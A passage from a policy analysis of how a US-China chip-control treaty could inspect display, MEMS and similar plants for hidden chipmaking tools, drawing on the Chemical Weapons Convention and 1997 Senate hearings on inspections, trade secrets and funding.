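A promise not to use declarations for export controls would be hard to enforce, since officials would remember what they had read. Giving the full forms only to the inspectorate would be safer. Other governments would see each plant's name, location, main product and range of cleanroom area, which is enough to notice if a display plant is missing from the declarations. They would have to trust the inspectorate about the tools in each plant, so China and the United States would both want their own nationals on its staff.

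*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists three obstacles to China joining an international AI agency: Chinese objections to American chip controls, general hostility between the two countries, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. The paper describes an agency of American allies as more likely. Such an agency could inspect plants in Japan or South Korea, but not in China, where half the display plants are.

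### The plants that other countries would open

The duties would also fall on plants outside China. The table lists the main kinds of plant in each place, based on where the large manufacturers operate.

| Place | AI chip supply chain | Adjacent plants | Hardest to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Logic, memory, packaging | Displays, solar, LEDs, some MEMS | Plants making military chips, and fabs under American sanctions |
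| United States | Logic, memory | MEMS, compound semiconductors | Radar-chip plants |
| Taiwan | Most advanced logic, packaging, memory | Displays, compound semiconductors | Any plant, if Beijing disputes Taiwan's status |
| South Korea | Memory, logic | Displays | Leading OLED display plants |
| Japan | Memory, some logic | Displays, MEMS, compound semiconductors | Sensor and radar-chip plants |
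| Europe | Some logic | MEMS, compound semiconductors | Radar-chip plants |

The most intrusive monitoring would take place mainly outside China. Only 10 to 20 of the 40 to 70 advanced logic sites are Chinese, and companies elsewhere make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors might be stationed permanently at these logic and memory fabs, but would visit a Chinese display plant for one day every few years. Chinese negotiators could present this to their own industry as a good bargain. They might still resent it, because the foreign fabs would be allowed to keep making more advanced chips than China can.

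Defence plants would be a problem for both the United States and China. For data centres, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. A chip treaty could treat radar-chip plants similarly. But if the United States could exempt any plant it called sensitive, so could China, and either could use an exempt plant to hide a production line. The treaty should limit each state to a few such plants, perhaps five, and still require that inspectors be allowed to look in from the doorway.

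South Korea legally protects its OLED technology and has prosecuted people for passing display secrets to Chinese companies. It would surely reject a Chinese display engineer as an inspector, just as China might reject an American one. If every chipmaking country rejected inspectors from rival countries, the inspectorate would need experts from countries without a chip industry, which have few of them.

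Taiwan is a more basic problem. It isn't a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Beijing would oppose its joining a chip treaty as a state. China's central government submits chemical declarations for Hong Kong and Macao, but Taiwan would refuse that arrangement. A better precedent is the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan under older agreements that involve the United States, without recognising Taiwan as a state.

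### What the Senate demanded in 1997

American politicians had many of the same worries about chemical inspections that Chinese politicians might have about chip inspections. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard from business witnesses on 15 April 1997, two weeks before the Convention took effect. Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported the Convention. His members had helped write the rules on inspections and trade secrets. They had run seven trial inspections at chemical plants, according to *Industry, business support CWC*, a White House paper on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

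The chemical companies had a commercial motive too. The Convention restricts chemical trade with countries that stay out, and the White House estimated in its paper that staying out would put $500 million to $600 million of American trade a year at risk. In a letter quoted in the Congressional Record, 53 chief executives warned that they would lose foreign sales if the Senate refused to ratify. Display and MEMS companies would have no such reason to support a chip treaty unless it offered them something, such as faster export licences for plants in good standing.

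Opponents said the cost would be heavy. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, thought the Convention would affect 3,000 to 8,000 businesses. The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 sites to file declarations, over 90% of them on a simple three-page form, and about 40 to receive a routine inspection each year. Another speech in the Congressional Record put the direct cost to industry at more than $200 million a year. That would average more than $100,000 for each of the 2,000 sites, which is hard to believe when most would file only the short form.

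Some of the opposition came from confusion about which companies the Convention covered. The owner of a pipe company testified against it, and Senator Joe Biden then pointed out that inspectors would have no reason to visit the company. A chip treaty that named whole industries would alarm many small solar and LED companies in the same way.

The risk to trade secrets was a better objection. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical feared that a rival could copy his processes after seeing how he arranged his equipment or what temperatures he used. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department replied that inspectors would not visit Dixie for at least three years, and that officials would agree with the company beforehand on what inspectors could see.

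Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, raised an objection that was harder to answer. She described a mock inspection at a rocket-propellant plant, in which samples taken outside the building revealed classified details of the propellant and how the plant made it. Covering the equipment would not have prevented this. A chip treaty could avoid the problem by banning chemical sampling at plants in adjacent industries, where inspectors mainly need to see machines.

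The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions (Arms Control Association, *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*). No sample may leave the United States for analysis, and if a company refuses inspectors entry, officials must get a warrant. The president also had to certify that the Convention would not weaken American export controls. The resolution limits American contributions to $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation (U.S. Senate, 1997). The government must also withhold half its contribution if an OPCW employee's leak of an American company's secrets causes the company a loss and the employee keeps legal immunity, unless the company obtains a satisfactory settlement.

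China and the United States both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, but inspectors made their first routine visits to American chemical plants only in 2000, more than two years after they began visiting plants in other countries. Congress had been slow to pass the law that companies needed before they could file declarations, as Issues in Science and Technology reported in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*. China would be unlikely to accept such a gap in a chip treaty, so inspections should begin only when both countries have passed the laws they need. Chinese negotiators will probably demand any protection that the Senate does.

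### What recent work says about access

Recent proposals offer little evidence about whether chip-related companies would admit inspectors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses three ways to verify AI commitments, based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. It concludes that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

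Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. But these developers don't own display or MEMS plants, so their request doesn't show whether the plants' owners would agree to monitoring.

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that outsiders should be able to check AI developers' records instead of taking them on trust. Cryptography can already prove some facts about a model without revealing its weights or data. If the Chinese government liked this approach, it might prefer remote checks to visits. But someone would still have to look inside adjacent plants, because no calculation can prove that a plant doesn't contain a lithography scanner.

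Others expect politics to be the main difficulty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over AI hardware makes even safety talks between the two governments vulnerable to disputes about access and relative advantage. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, finds that domestic and international politics have obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. He still recommends doing the technical work before an agreement looks likely.

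### Ways to share the load

A limit of 20 visits a year is already generous to China. In a programme of 100 visits, China would receive at most a fifth, although it would have a third or more of the plants in the four industries that file the full form. A lower limit would weaken the system considerably. Halving the visits would cut from 71% to 43% the chance that inspectors reach any one of the 50 most suitable plants within three years.

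China might find its quota of visits easier to accept if the United States had the same one. The New START nuclear treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Suppose China has 120 plants on the full list and the United States has 60. The formula of three visits plus 15% of plants, with a maximum of 20, would give China 20 visits and the United States 12. Raising the American quota to 20 would cost only roughly €250,000 to €640,000 a year. Lowering China's quota to 12 instead would save money but make it easier to hide a production line in China.

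A government could check its own plants before international inspectors arrived. China's provincial offices could probably correct many of the small mistakes that take up time on chemical inspections. They would not help find a hidden production line that the government itself had ordered. National checks should therefore improve declarations without replacing any international visits.

China wants repeat chemical inspections to focus on sites where earlier visits left questions or where production has changed a lot. This is sensible for chemicals, but a plant with a clean record can acquire a chip line within a year or so. Also, if the inspectorate halves the odds of a visit for clean plants but makes the same number of visits overall, the relief disappears once nearly every plant is clean. A plant with two clean visits could instead file a shorter form and have a smaller inspection team,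 as long as it reported no new tools or empty cleanrooms.

The OPCW funds industry inspections from its members' regular contributions, while states with chemical weapons reimburse it for checking the weapons and their destruction. A chip treaty should likewise charge display, solar, compound-semiconductor and MEMS plants nothing for inspections, because they aren't doing anything the treaty restricts. It could also pay them for staff time. If each visit took 20 working days of staff time at €500 a day, compensation for China's 20 visits a year would come to €200,000.

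Getting governments to pay would be harder. According to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026), the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, and its unpaid dues have left the OPCW short of money. Under the Convention, a member loses its vote once it owes more than two years of contributions, but the Senate declared in 1997 that the United States should keep its vote if Congress refused to pay. A chip treaty could set a stricter penalty, under which a state in arrears couldn't request inspections but would still have to accept them.

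**Phasing in.** A three-year delay before routine visits would give companies time to prepare, and Reinsch used the same delay to reassure Dixie Chemical. The delay would be risky if China's production of scanners grew quickly during it. Governments could use the time for trial visits, as American chemical companies did before 1997. Similarly, in 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its own site.

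The two governments could start with trial inspections of one display plant in China and one MEMS plant in the United States. The hosts could put an old lithography scanner in one of several closed rooms and see whether the visiting team found it within a day. Both industries would learn how much of their trade secrets the visitors saw, and negotiators would get their first real figures for how often such a search succeeds.
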